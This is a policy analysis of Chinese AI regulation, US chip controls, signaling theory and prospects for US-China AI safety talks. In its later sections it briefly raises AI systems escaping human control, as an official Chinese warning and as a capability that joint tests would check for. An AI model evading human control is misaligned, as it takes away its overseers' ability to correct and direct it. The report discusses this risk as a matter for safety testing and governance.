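Some figures quoted for China's lag are for open-weight models in general, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In September, Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of task a model can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains Mozilla's estimate. Neither figure covers closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

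Experts disagree about how far China lags the US in AI partly because they assessed the gap in different months. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By December, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, was arguing in ChinaTalk that evaluations over the past year had consistently put China behind.

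Most of the evidence for 2026 suggests that Chinese AI lags American AI by three to eight months. All of this evidence concerns public models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Chinese models' lag on the Progress Index shortened as the rules accumulated, whereas it should have lengthened if the rules were a growing drag on capability. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. American open-weight developers, who have no filing requirement, are further behind. Their best model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. These developers are a poor comparison group because the strongest American labs keep their best models closed, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that filing holds Chinese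 models back.

### Chips are the tighter limit

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the early controls had a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any.

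The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved against that practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies worldwide and covers chips that are switched to this use after their original sale. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

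The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Business Times equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than five months to train it. Linked data centers count as one, so a developer can't easily get around the limit by splitting a training run across several sites.

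The rule gives operators that already provide these services until 17 February 2027 to get permission from BIS, which will consider requests case by case, according to VOA, the American government broadcaster. The public can comment until 19 January.

Two Chinese labs have reportedly fallen behind schedule or expect to. The Business Times reports that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. One unnamed person partly blamed the delay on American companies' increasingly effective defenses against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

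Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training capacity and prefers foreign suppliers. A person who knows its operations said losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the usual gap between major releases from six months to 12 or more. The next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around mid-2027. The person also said defenses against distillation had already slowed the company.

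These accounts are weak evidence because they come from a handful of anonymous people, and neither company answered Reuters' questions. The rule was about a week old when Reuters published, so it is very unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its date. The rule's effects on both labs are still forecasts, and Moonshot's worst case assumes the company loses all access, which may not happen under case-by-case licensing.

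The analysts VOA interviewed find the general picture plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defenses against distillation to hurt first, because they affect the later stage of training, which developers use to update existing models. A shortage of computing power instead affects the huge initial training runs behind each new flagship model. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips.

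Huawei's chips can't yet fully replace Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Huawei chip has half the memory. China has plenty of electricity to run less efficient chips in large numbers, but Qian argues that this can't make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory, which is the real constraint on Chinese labs. Qian adds that the shortage makes it harder to recruit researchers from America, because they would have less freedom to try new ideas.

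Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Chan also expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic hardware could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

By comparison, the effect of regulation on frontier models looks small. Filing delayed some launches by several months when the system was new, but Moonshot released a flagship model every six months under the filing rules, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A chip shortage delays the training itself, and does so for every new model. If Moonshot's release intervals do stretch to a year, it will release half as many flagship models over the same period.

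## Why does Beijing regulate AI?

China's AI rules have slowed its companies down and cost them money, so officials presumably expect something in return. Most of the evidence points to domestic concerns about what people read, economic growth and, increasingly, job losses. Beijing also issues AI statements for foreigners, but it aims them at developing countries at least as much as at Washington.

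The first rules grew out of domestic scandals. In April 2018 Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a popular news app, for circulating inappropriate content, and its owner, ByteDance, blamed the app's recommendation algorithms. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang (2024) argues that fear of losing control over public discourse was the main driver of Beijing's early moves on AI. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) also stresses the influence of face-swapping apps and investigative journalism. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan (2026) says in *Progressive AI regulation* that regulators stepped in when particular products caused public concern.

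### The cycle of control and growth

Beijing is strict in some years and relaxed in others, which those scandals don't explain. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan attribute the swings to how confident leaders feel about Chinese technology and how well the economy is doing. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
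|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on tech companies, first algorithm and deepfake rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, general AI law postponed |
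| Since early 2025 | Competitive again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Unsettled |

During the crackdown, regulators halted the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition at the time, so China's leaders thought the industry could withstand these measures. When ChatGPT came out, they realized they had misjudged their position.

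Singer and Sheehan write that in 2025 the two drivers pointed in different directions for the first time since 2017, because technology looked strong and the economy weak. They therefore forecast only cautiously that Beijing would be harder to predict, that early signs suggested more control, and that an economic recovery would probably bring still more.

The first period fits this account poorly. The economy was growing well while leaders thought their technology was behind, so the two drivers had arguably diverged before. Since that period produced few rules, technological confidence may matter more than growth. But four periods are not many to generalize from, and the outcomes of three were already known when the account was written.

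Events in 2026 partly support the forecast. The economy stayed weak, yet Beijing added ethics reviews, rules on companion chatbots, travel approvals for AI executives and a draft export control. It also accepted new chatbots faster than ever during the same months.

The companion rules show both impulses. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (February 2026), Singer and Sheehan judged that China's progress in AI had emboldened regulators somewhat, but not enough to impose many new duties on companies. They expected the CAC to soften or drop a draft clause barring companies from training on users' conversations without their separate consent. Existing standards let companies train on conversations by default, as long as users can find the opt-out within four clicks.

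The narrower final rules followed in April and take a "prudent and inclusive" approach, according to MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026). A University of Cologne blog reports that even violations that harm someone's life or health carry a maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a company like ByteDance.

The cycle fits 2026 reasonably well, but a simpler explanation fits about as well. Officials tightened control over people, exports and emotionally risky products, where doing so caused little short-term harm to China's competitiveness, and kept easing the process every public chatbot must go through.

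### How the 2023 draft was softened

The regulation on generative AI is the best-documented case of Beijing backing down. The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Article 4 of the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), requires generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer could have guaranteed that, because language models learn from vast amounts of text that contains errors and contradictions, and they can make things up even when the text is right.

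Comments on the draft generative AI rules closed on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. The CAC also had to negotiate with other parts of the government, and Angela Zhang reads the final text, released in July, as a sign that the officials who favored AI development had won.

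| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to increase them |
| Scope | Includes research and development | Exempts work that is not offered to the public |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Only services that could shape public opinion |
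| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain, with no deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | A warning or reduced functions may be enough |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | Left to other laws |

The scope may have changed less than it appears, because the Chinese wording of the draft can also be read as covering only research that leads to a public service. The accuracy requirement changed substantially. The draft required companies to guarantee accuracy, whereas the final text requires them to make a serious effort to achieve it, which Angela Zhang compares to a negligence standard.

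Companies did not get their way on politics, since the final text kept the requirement to uphold "core socialist values". Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in an article title quoted by the Carnegie Endowment: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

This history counts against the view that the rules are mainly a signal to rivals. If Beijing had written them mainly to impress foreigners, the stricter April draft would have served it better. Instead, the CAC published that draft, let Chinese critics challenge it, and publicly replaced it with a weaker version. The arguments were about retraining deadlines and data quality, which matter far more to Baidu than to foreign diplomats.

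During the trade war of 2018 to 2020, Angela Zhang explains, American negotiators sought reassurance from Beijing by pressing it to amend its national laws on technology transfer and intellectual property. They saw national law as more credible because courts and many agencies apply it, which makes it hard to reverse quietly. The generative AI rules, by contrast, are interim measures that ministries can rewrite on their own.

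Diplomats can still cite the rules abroad, but foreign opinion does not seem to have shaped the text.

Similar bargaining began over the companion rules in December 2025. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, who expected AI companies to object collectively and the final rules to change significantly. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, adds that pushing back against the government is just part of the job for people in such roles.

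### A signal to Chinese business

Angela Zhang thinks the 2023 rules are a signal to Chinese investors and officials rather than to foreign rivals. Chinese regulators have wide discretion and answer to superiors who can end their careers, so they study each new law for clues about what the leadership wants. They could tell from the softened text of the 2023 rules that they should go easy on AI companies. The softening also reassured investors after a crackdown that had cut the value of Chinese tech companies by more than $1 trillion.

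Zhang's evidence is mostly about enforcement. Eleven companies received approval on 31 August 2023, only about two weeks after the rules took effect. By early 2024, no Chinese authority had used the AI rules to hold a company responsible for an AI-related infringement. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court also granted copyright in an AI-generated image, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI. Zhang also points out that the state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little incentive to regulate them harshly.

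This seems to conflict with Sheehan's report that some companies waited months for approval. Both can be true if regulators approved a few prominent companies first and made the rest wait. Zhang also describes some tough enforcement. In early 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and that summer Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. She concludes that Beijing controls information strictly but is lenient with the industry in most other respects.

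That evidence stops in early 2024. Legal 500 now describes regulators moving from writing rules to active supervision, and the police inspections of 2026 also suggest this shift. A harsher turn would fit Zhang's view, reported in The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, that Chinese regulation goes from lax to suddenly strict and back to lax, as it did for Alibaba and Tencent.

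Zhang's account differs from the Carnegie cycle on what would trigger the next crackdown. Singer and Sheehan tie it to the leadership's confidence, while Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once AI causes obvious harm, because inaction would damage the Party's legitimacy. She worries that by then it could be too late.

### Jobs

Fear of unemployment is a newer motive. In early 2024, Sheehan asked about a dozen people who inform Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade, and they put jobs sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific" in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, but official language changed in the same direction. TC260 referred in its 2024 safety framework to AI transforming traditional views on employment, and in the 2025 version it warned of a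 significant decline in demand for traditional labor.

Several of Sheehan's contacts trace the change to Wuhan, where Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service in 2024. A local taxi company published a letter accusing tech companies of taking drivers' livelihoods, and the subject drew wide attention online after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralyzed the service by booking cars and cancelling at the last minute, but he could find no record of it. If it happened, it would help explain why a brief online controversy had such an effect, since the Party pays close attention to collective action over economic grievances.

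The policy response to AI's effect on jobs is still limited. The AI Plus plan called for assessments of AI's employment risks, and a national standard later offered voluntary guidance on how to do them. In one Beijing case, an arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss someone simply because AI could now do the job. In January 2026 the labor ministry promised a policy on AI and employment, but nothing concrete had appeared two months later. Xi has long criticized generous welfare states, so slowing layoffs may appeal to officials more than paying people who lose their jobs.

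Concern about jobs may also be changing how the ministries behave. Sheehan hears that the CAC, once feared by tech companies, now offers to help them comply, while the growth-minded NDRC is increasingly worried about employment. He warns that some of this is rumor. The NDRC's formal standing is easier to check. According to Latham & Watkins, it signed both the 2023 rules and the companion rules second, after the CAC.

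So far, these labor measures restrict employers who replace workers with AI. They don't restrict the labs that build it.

### What China tells foreigners

Beijing's diplomatic documents fit the signal reading better. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The forum, a gathering for China's overseas infrastructure program, drew representatives of more than 130 developing countries. The initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights in developing and governing AI, and for developing countries to have a larger say.

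Washington had tightened its chip restrictions the day before. Angela Zhang sees the announcement as an attempt to rally other countries against those restrictions. Chinese officials can hardly have drafted it overnight, but the timing strengthened their case. Zhang adds that China has little influence in the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich democracies that it does not belong to, so it relies on the United Nations and technical standards bodies.

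In July 2025, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give it a forum of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement with China, according to Associated Press' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). State media describe the organization as an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

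Xi spoke in Shanghai the next day, to an audience that included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. Part of the speech was plainly about Washington. Xi said AI should not be a "solo performance by any single country" and governments should stop stretching the idea of national security. But the concrete offers were for poorer countries: 5,000 training places over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI early-warning system for dangerous weather. Xi also promised closer cooperation with regional groups in Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa and Latin America.

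Offers like these can win China votes in the United Nations and customers for its models, whatever American officials think of the offers. Most of the audience for them is outside the United States, so not every Chinese statement on AI is a message to Washington.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argues that international standing drives Beijing's whole approach to AI governance. He notes that the 2017 national AI plan put China's international status ahead of security and economic growth among AI's benefits. An official commentary on a recent safety framework says the framework will "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

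That commentary is good evidence that even a domestic technical document is written partly for foreign buyers, but weaker evidence that the binding rules are. Foreign customers gain nothing from a Chinese chatbot's answers about "core socialist values", and some will be put off by them.

### What does Beijing want from AI?

The AI Plus plan is the clearest statement of Chinese aims. It covers six areas, from scientific research to government. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes the goal as AI assistants in factories and city services, and smart infrastructure that manages traffic and energy use. The plan is modeled on Internet Plus, a 2010s campaign in which Beijing set the direction while local governments and private investors supplied much of the money.

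Singer doubts it will work again. Funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade, and local governments are deep in debt. Investors paid to expand food delivery apps that already worked, whereas a hospital may need years of development before AI fits its procedures. Even if the targets are missed, they would still be evidence of Beijing's priorities.

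Other analysts also see broad adoption as Beijing's main aim. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* contrasts America's huge bet on frontier models with narrower Chinese investments in manufacturing and consumer products. openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* says China's leaders need AI to make up for a shrinking workforce and a property slump but fear the unrest that mass layoffs could cause. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which was issued in March 2026 and runs to 2030, reflects that fear by telling officials to address AI's effect on employment.

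The competing view is that Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. This view is most common in the United States, where opponents of regulation warn that slowing down would let China build AGI first. ChinAI attributes a similar view, of a two-year sprint to superintelligence, to Dario Amodei and many of the people who shaped the 2022 American chip controls.

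Official Chinese plans and remarks by Xi support some of this. The 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Xi called AI a "strategic lever" in the global technology contest, according to the China Media Project. The Associated Press reports that the new Five-Year Plan also prioritizes frontier science and technology, including AI.

But Beijing can want to lead in AI without wanting AGI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, when leaders set the 2030 goal, they mostly had surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation in mind. The evidence that Beijing wants broad adoption is more direct, because it consists of targets, deadlines and instructions to officials. An AGI drive has to be inferred from general ambition, although a secret program would not appear in public plans.

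The two aims also overlap. Factories and hospitals will get more out of AI if Chinese labs build better models. A country short of advanced chips also has good reason to emphasize adoption, whatever its preferences. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI was close, they could redirect many of the same labs, engineers and chips toward it without first building an industry.

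## How can a rival tell a real commitment from a cheap statement?

Suppose the Chinese government announces that it will restrict dangerous AI research. Officials in Washington would have to ask whether a government with no such plan might have made the same announcement. If so, the announcement is cheap talk, a statement that is no harder to make when the speaker doesn't mean it. A costly signal is an act that a government would lose too much by imitating if it didn't intend to keep its word. An honest government may lose little or nothing by it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) stresses that a signal is credible because of what a dishonest sender would lose by sending it.

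### How far should an announcement change anyone's mind?

In a hypothetical case, a rival is 40% confident that a government is sincere, meaning that it will restrict dangerous research. Sincere governments make a public safety statement 90% of the time, and insincere ones 80% of the time. Out of 100 such governments, 40 would be sincere, and 36 of those would make the statement. Of the 60 insincere governments, 48 would make it too. Sincere governments would therefore make 36 of the 84 statements, so hearing one should raise the rival's confidence only from 40% to about 43%.

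Now suppose the government requires a license for large training runs, a measure that sincere governments take 60% of the time and insincere ones 10%. That gives 24 sincere governments and 6 insincere ones, so the rival's confidence should rise to 80%.

Both results come from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the act = odds before × (chance that a sincere government acts ÷ chance that an insincere one does)

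The starting odds are 2 to 3. The statement multiplies them by 1.125, and the license multiplies them by 6. It would take about 15 independent statements to match one license, and in practice statements aren't independent, because a government that has made one insincere promise can easily make another.

A rival can learn more from silence than from a statement that is easy to make. If the same government refused to make the statement, the rival's confidence should fall to 25%, so even insincere governments have a reason to keep making such statements.

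Two people can also see the same law, reason correctly and still disagree. Someone who starts out 10% confident that the government is sincere should be only 40% confident after the licensing law. Someone who starts at 40% but thinks half of all insincere governments would pass such a law should end up at 44% rather than 80%. Much of the argument about China is over how often an insincere government would do the same thing.

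*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that even cheap talk between diplomats can change how states see each other's intentions. States that feel threatened may arm, find new allies or strike first, so a government has reason to be careful with hostile language. The same reasoning lends less credibility to reassurances, because a friendly statement doesn't usually provoke a rival to arm.

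### Tying hands and sinking costs

The standard account of costly signals, political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), describes two ways for leaders to make themselves believed. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilize troops. Leaders who tie their hands lose something only if they break the promise, while sunk costs are gone either way.

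Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signaling. Tying hands is a commitment because it changes what a government will later find worthwhile, while sinking costs signals what the government already wants. A rival worried about AI systems that don't exist yet would probably prefer the commitment.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon also noted that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't hold in every real case.

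*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more types of costly signal. In one, the costs come later whatever happens, and in the other, they come up front but shrink if the government keeps its word. In a 2023 study for CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four types to AI.

| Type of cost | When the government pays | Does keeping its word reduce the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
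| Tied hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | Up front | No | Licensing and registration of algorithms |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing checks on AI systems and on the use of chips in data centers |
| Reducible | Up front | Yes, over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

By this classification, China's filing system is a sunk cost, but it fits the installment type at least as well, because companies must keep updating their question banks and officials must keep reviewing new services. Most real signals combine types. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, which costs money to build and then roughly $260 million a year to maintain.

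Who pays also matters. Companies bear most of the direct expense of filing, while the government loses any growth the delays prevent. A start-up's heavy loss from abandoning its chatbot is weak evidence of what Beijing would sacrifice. CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments.

A signal that costs little may not persuade a rival. In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands signals were more credible than free ones only when the cost was high. Only reducible costs added credibility even when they were small. Experiments can't reproduce years of rivalry, but the result suggests that a modest paperwork burden on Chinese developers would do little to change minds in Washington.

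### Reassurance is harder than a threat

In most of Fearon's examples, a government wants to show resolve by convincing others that it will fight. A government that promises to limit its AI research has to show instead that it is less dangerous than it looks. Yoder argues that this is systematically harder, for reasons the invented example can easily illustrate.

A weak country has to cooperate whatever its intentions. In the early 2000s China had made little effort to overturn the international order, but some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have behaved well while it was growing stronger. Similarly, Chinese AI labs trail American ones by several months and are short of chips, so Beijing could gain from a worldwide slowdown whether or not it cared about safety. This makes an insincere government more likely to call for a slowdown, so the call is weaker evidence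 of sincerity.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, found the same difficulty when they asked how Washington could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders and their aims also change. China's record supports this second worry, since the CAC softened its generative AI rules within months once officials believed China had fallen behind.

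Public promises to a rival are also hard to enforce. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or didn't punish broken assurances at all. Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, so they have even less to fear from voters.

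Even a government that sincerely wants to prevent dangerous research may hesitate to restrict its own labs while a rival's continue. Suppose only 20% of sincere governments would require the license, instead of 60%. Seeing it adopted would then raise the rival's confidence from 40% to 57%, rather than to 80%, and not seeing it adopted would lower that confidence only to 37%. So a missing limit on Chinese training runs is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem.

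Reassurance is still possible. Patell and Guest point out that a rival doesn't have to be certain, only confident enough not to do something drastic. They also propose "foreclosure guarantees", which make a promise difficult or impossible to break. One idea is hardware that prevents an AI system from having certain capabilities, though the strongest versions depend on technology that nobody has built.

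### Rules meant for someone else

A single Chinese rule can have several audiences. The softened 2023 text, for instance, mattered to investors and officials at home as well as to foreign governments. If an act helps a government with one audience, the government may take it for that reason alone, so the other audiences should treat it as weaker evidence of commitment. The same act can also send conflicting messages. CSET gives the example of American support for "democratic AI", which signals Washington's values but may alienate partners who don't share them.

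Foreigners can still learn from rules adopted for domestic reasons. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jervis, Robert*, the political scientist introduced a distinction in 1970 between signals and indices, which later became the distinction between cheap talk and costly signals. An index is behavior that requires too much sacrifice, or is too much a part of how a government works, to be a performance. The bargaining over the 2023 draft comes close to an index, because nobody staged it for Americans. It shows that officials will burden companies to control what chatbots say. The filing system also shows that the Chinese state can check more than a thousand AI services before launch, but not whether it would use that ability on a dangerous research project.

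A rule can burden AI companies without being evidence that the government will restrain AI development. A government racing toward more powerful AI might still delay chatbot releases to control political speech. If sincere and insincere governments are equally likely to require filing, the rival should still put the chance of sincerity at 40%.

Yoder describes the same problem in the South China Sea, where China might want territory for its natural resources, for national identity, or to control trade routes and shift the military balance. Washington cares little about the first two motives and a great deal about the others, but China could behave in much the same way under any of them. A government with hostile aims has a strong incentive to claim that its motives are harmless.

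### How governments misread each other

Even a good signal can fail if the people receiving it have already made up their minds. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argues that decision-makers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. This can be reasonable, since nobody can interpret facts without some theory. Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted Nazi actions into their existing views of Hitler, and Churchill's view happened to be right.

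Another of Jervis's hypotheses is that governments tend to see a rival as more united than it is. An American who assumes that Beijing follows one plan may see a strict draft followed by a mild final text as a trick, when the real cause was bargaining between ministries.

Governments also wrongly assume that a rival's foreign ministry speaks for the whole state. In 1918 the Allies wrongly concluded that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with a foreign minister who held a minority view. American diplomats could similarly misread Chinese AI policy, because the CAC, rather than the Foreign Ministry, leads on the rules developers follow.

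Contradictory evidence is easiest to dismiss when it arrives a little at a time. China has issued its AI rules one by one since 2022, so someone convinced that Beijing doesn't restrain its companies can dismiss each rule as it appears. Someone convinced that Beijing is cautious can also dismiss each new plan for rapid growth.

Jervis also thought that governments overestimate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it. This mistake can be self-fulfilling when each side arms out of fear of the other. But suspicion may still be sensible if trusting the wrong country would be disastrous. These were hypotheses that Jervis illustrated with psychology experiments and selected historical cases, so we can't infer from them how common each mistake is.

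One of Jervis's remedies is for officials to decide before events what evidence would count for and against their view. For a Chinese commitment to restrict dangerous AI research, a short list might be:

- Is the measure legally binding, and how easily could the government reverse it?
- Does it cover training and in-house research, or only public products?
- Has the government enforced it against a company it favors?
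- What has the government itself given up?
- Can outsiders check that developers are complying?

Legal force is the easiest of these tests to fake, because a government can pass a law and never apply it. Whether the rules cover model training matters more, because if they don't, the remaining tests apply to something other than frontier research. China's 2023 rules on generative AI have legal force but largely don't cover training.

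Enforcement is the strongest evidence of commitment when it harms Beijing's own interests. Closing an obscure start-up would barely affect Beijing, whereas stopping a training run at DeepSeek or Alibaba would set back a company it counts on. Beijing has punished a national champion before, when it fined Alibaba. A comparable penalty for dangerous AI research would be strong evidence, because a government that wanted only speed would have little reason to impose it. The small fines under the companion chatbot rules are much weaker evidence.

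Outside verification is the hardest to arrange. Open weights let foreigners test a finished model, as British and American evaluators did with Kimi K3, but they reveal little about what a lab is training or withholding. A rival would learn much more from continuing inspections, but these would also expose commercial and military secrets, so even an honest government might refuse them.

A measure can have some value without passing every test. TC260's safety framework fails the first, and the October export proposal fails the second because it covers only what leaves China. Chinese officials could apply the same tests to American measures, including the voluntary 30-day pre-release review that President Trump introduced by executive order in 2026.

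### AI safety in parallel

All these tests depend on laws and conduct that outsiders can observe, and they can observe little of frontier research. Talking to the other side can fill part of the gap. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes an approach to the dialogue called "AI safety in parallel".

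Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Binding agreements would help but wouldn't be necessary. Officials and researchers would meet to share warnings about new threats and ways to test for them, such as checking whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control.

Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build stronger systems. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety far more than capability. A method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

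The talks would also give each side a way to judge the other without trusting it. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", Americans can ask how Chinese labs test for it, what the tests have found and what happens when a model fails. Sheehan argues that such conversations often make it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem. This builds confidence in the other side's understanding of the problem, but not in its intentions.

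This works because a delegation that has never worked on the problem will struggle with detailed follow-up questions, even if it can read out a statement of concern. Good answers still wouldn't show that Beijing will restrain its labs, because a government racing to build the most powerful AI would also want to know how its models might fail, and could send excellent scientists to the talks. Sheehan accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee action, and would combine what Americans learn with a close assessment of China's interests. Poor answers might be more revealing, since a government can hardly guard against a danger that none of its experts can describe.

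Critics argue that Beijing will use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls. One contributor to *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a mid-2026 ChinaFile discussion among China specialists, concedes that they may be right. The only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little, and Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. But the contributor notes that limited agreements are possible, since Joe Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over nuclear weapons later that year.

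Sheehan shares the concern and says the United States should not trade looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety. Safety work takes sustained effort, and a government that does it only as a concession is unlikely to do it well. If Chinese officials want to discuss only that trade, Sheehan would walk away from the talks.

Yoder explains that states in a negotiation have reason to be honest about which issues matter most to them, because pressing hard on one usually means giving ground on another. If a Chinese delegation kept turning from pathogen tests to chips, it would reveal its priorities to Washington, whatever it said about safety in its opening statement.

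## Are China's frontier safety statements cover for continued rapid development?

Chinese officials have warned since 2024 that AI could escape human control, while Chinese labs have continued to build more capable AI. If the warnings are cover, they serve to hide or excuse that development.

Few named analysts argue outright that China's frontier safety statements are cover for continued rapid development, but several make parts of that argument. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), the analyst Hart says Beijing used its AI meetings with the Biden administration mainly to collect information about the United States. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who rates as "low" China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments. CNAS (2026),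 a Washington think tank, describes Kimi K3 as the leader among cheap, capable Chinese models with "a lack of guardrails". The ChinaFile discussion mentions critics who believe Beijing has long dissembled in areas from military contacts to arms control.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, argues more narrowly in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify." This argument doesn't accuse China of deceit, since it would be a reason to discount even a sincere Chinese promise.

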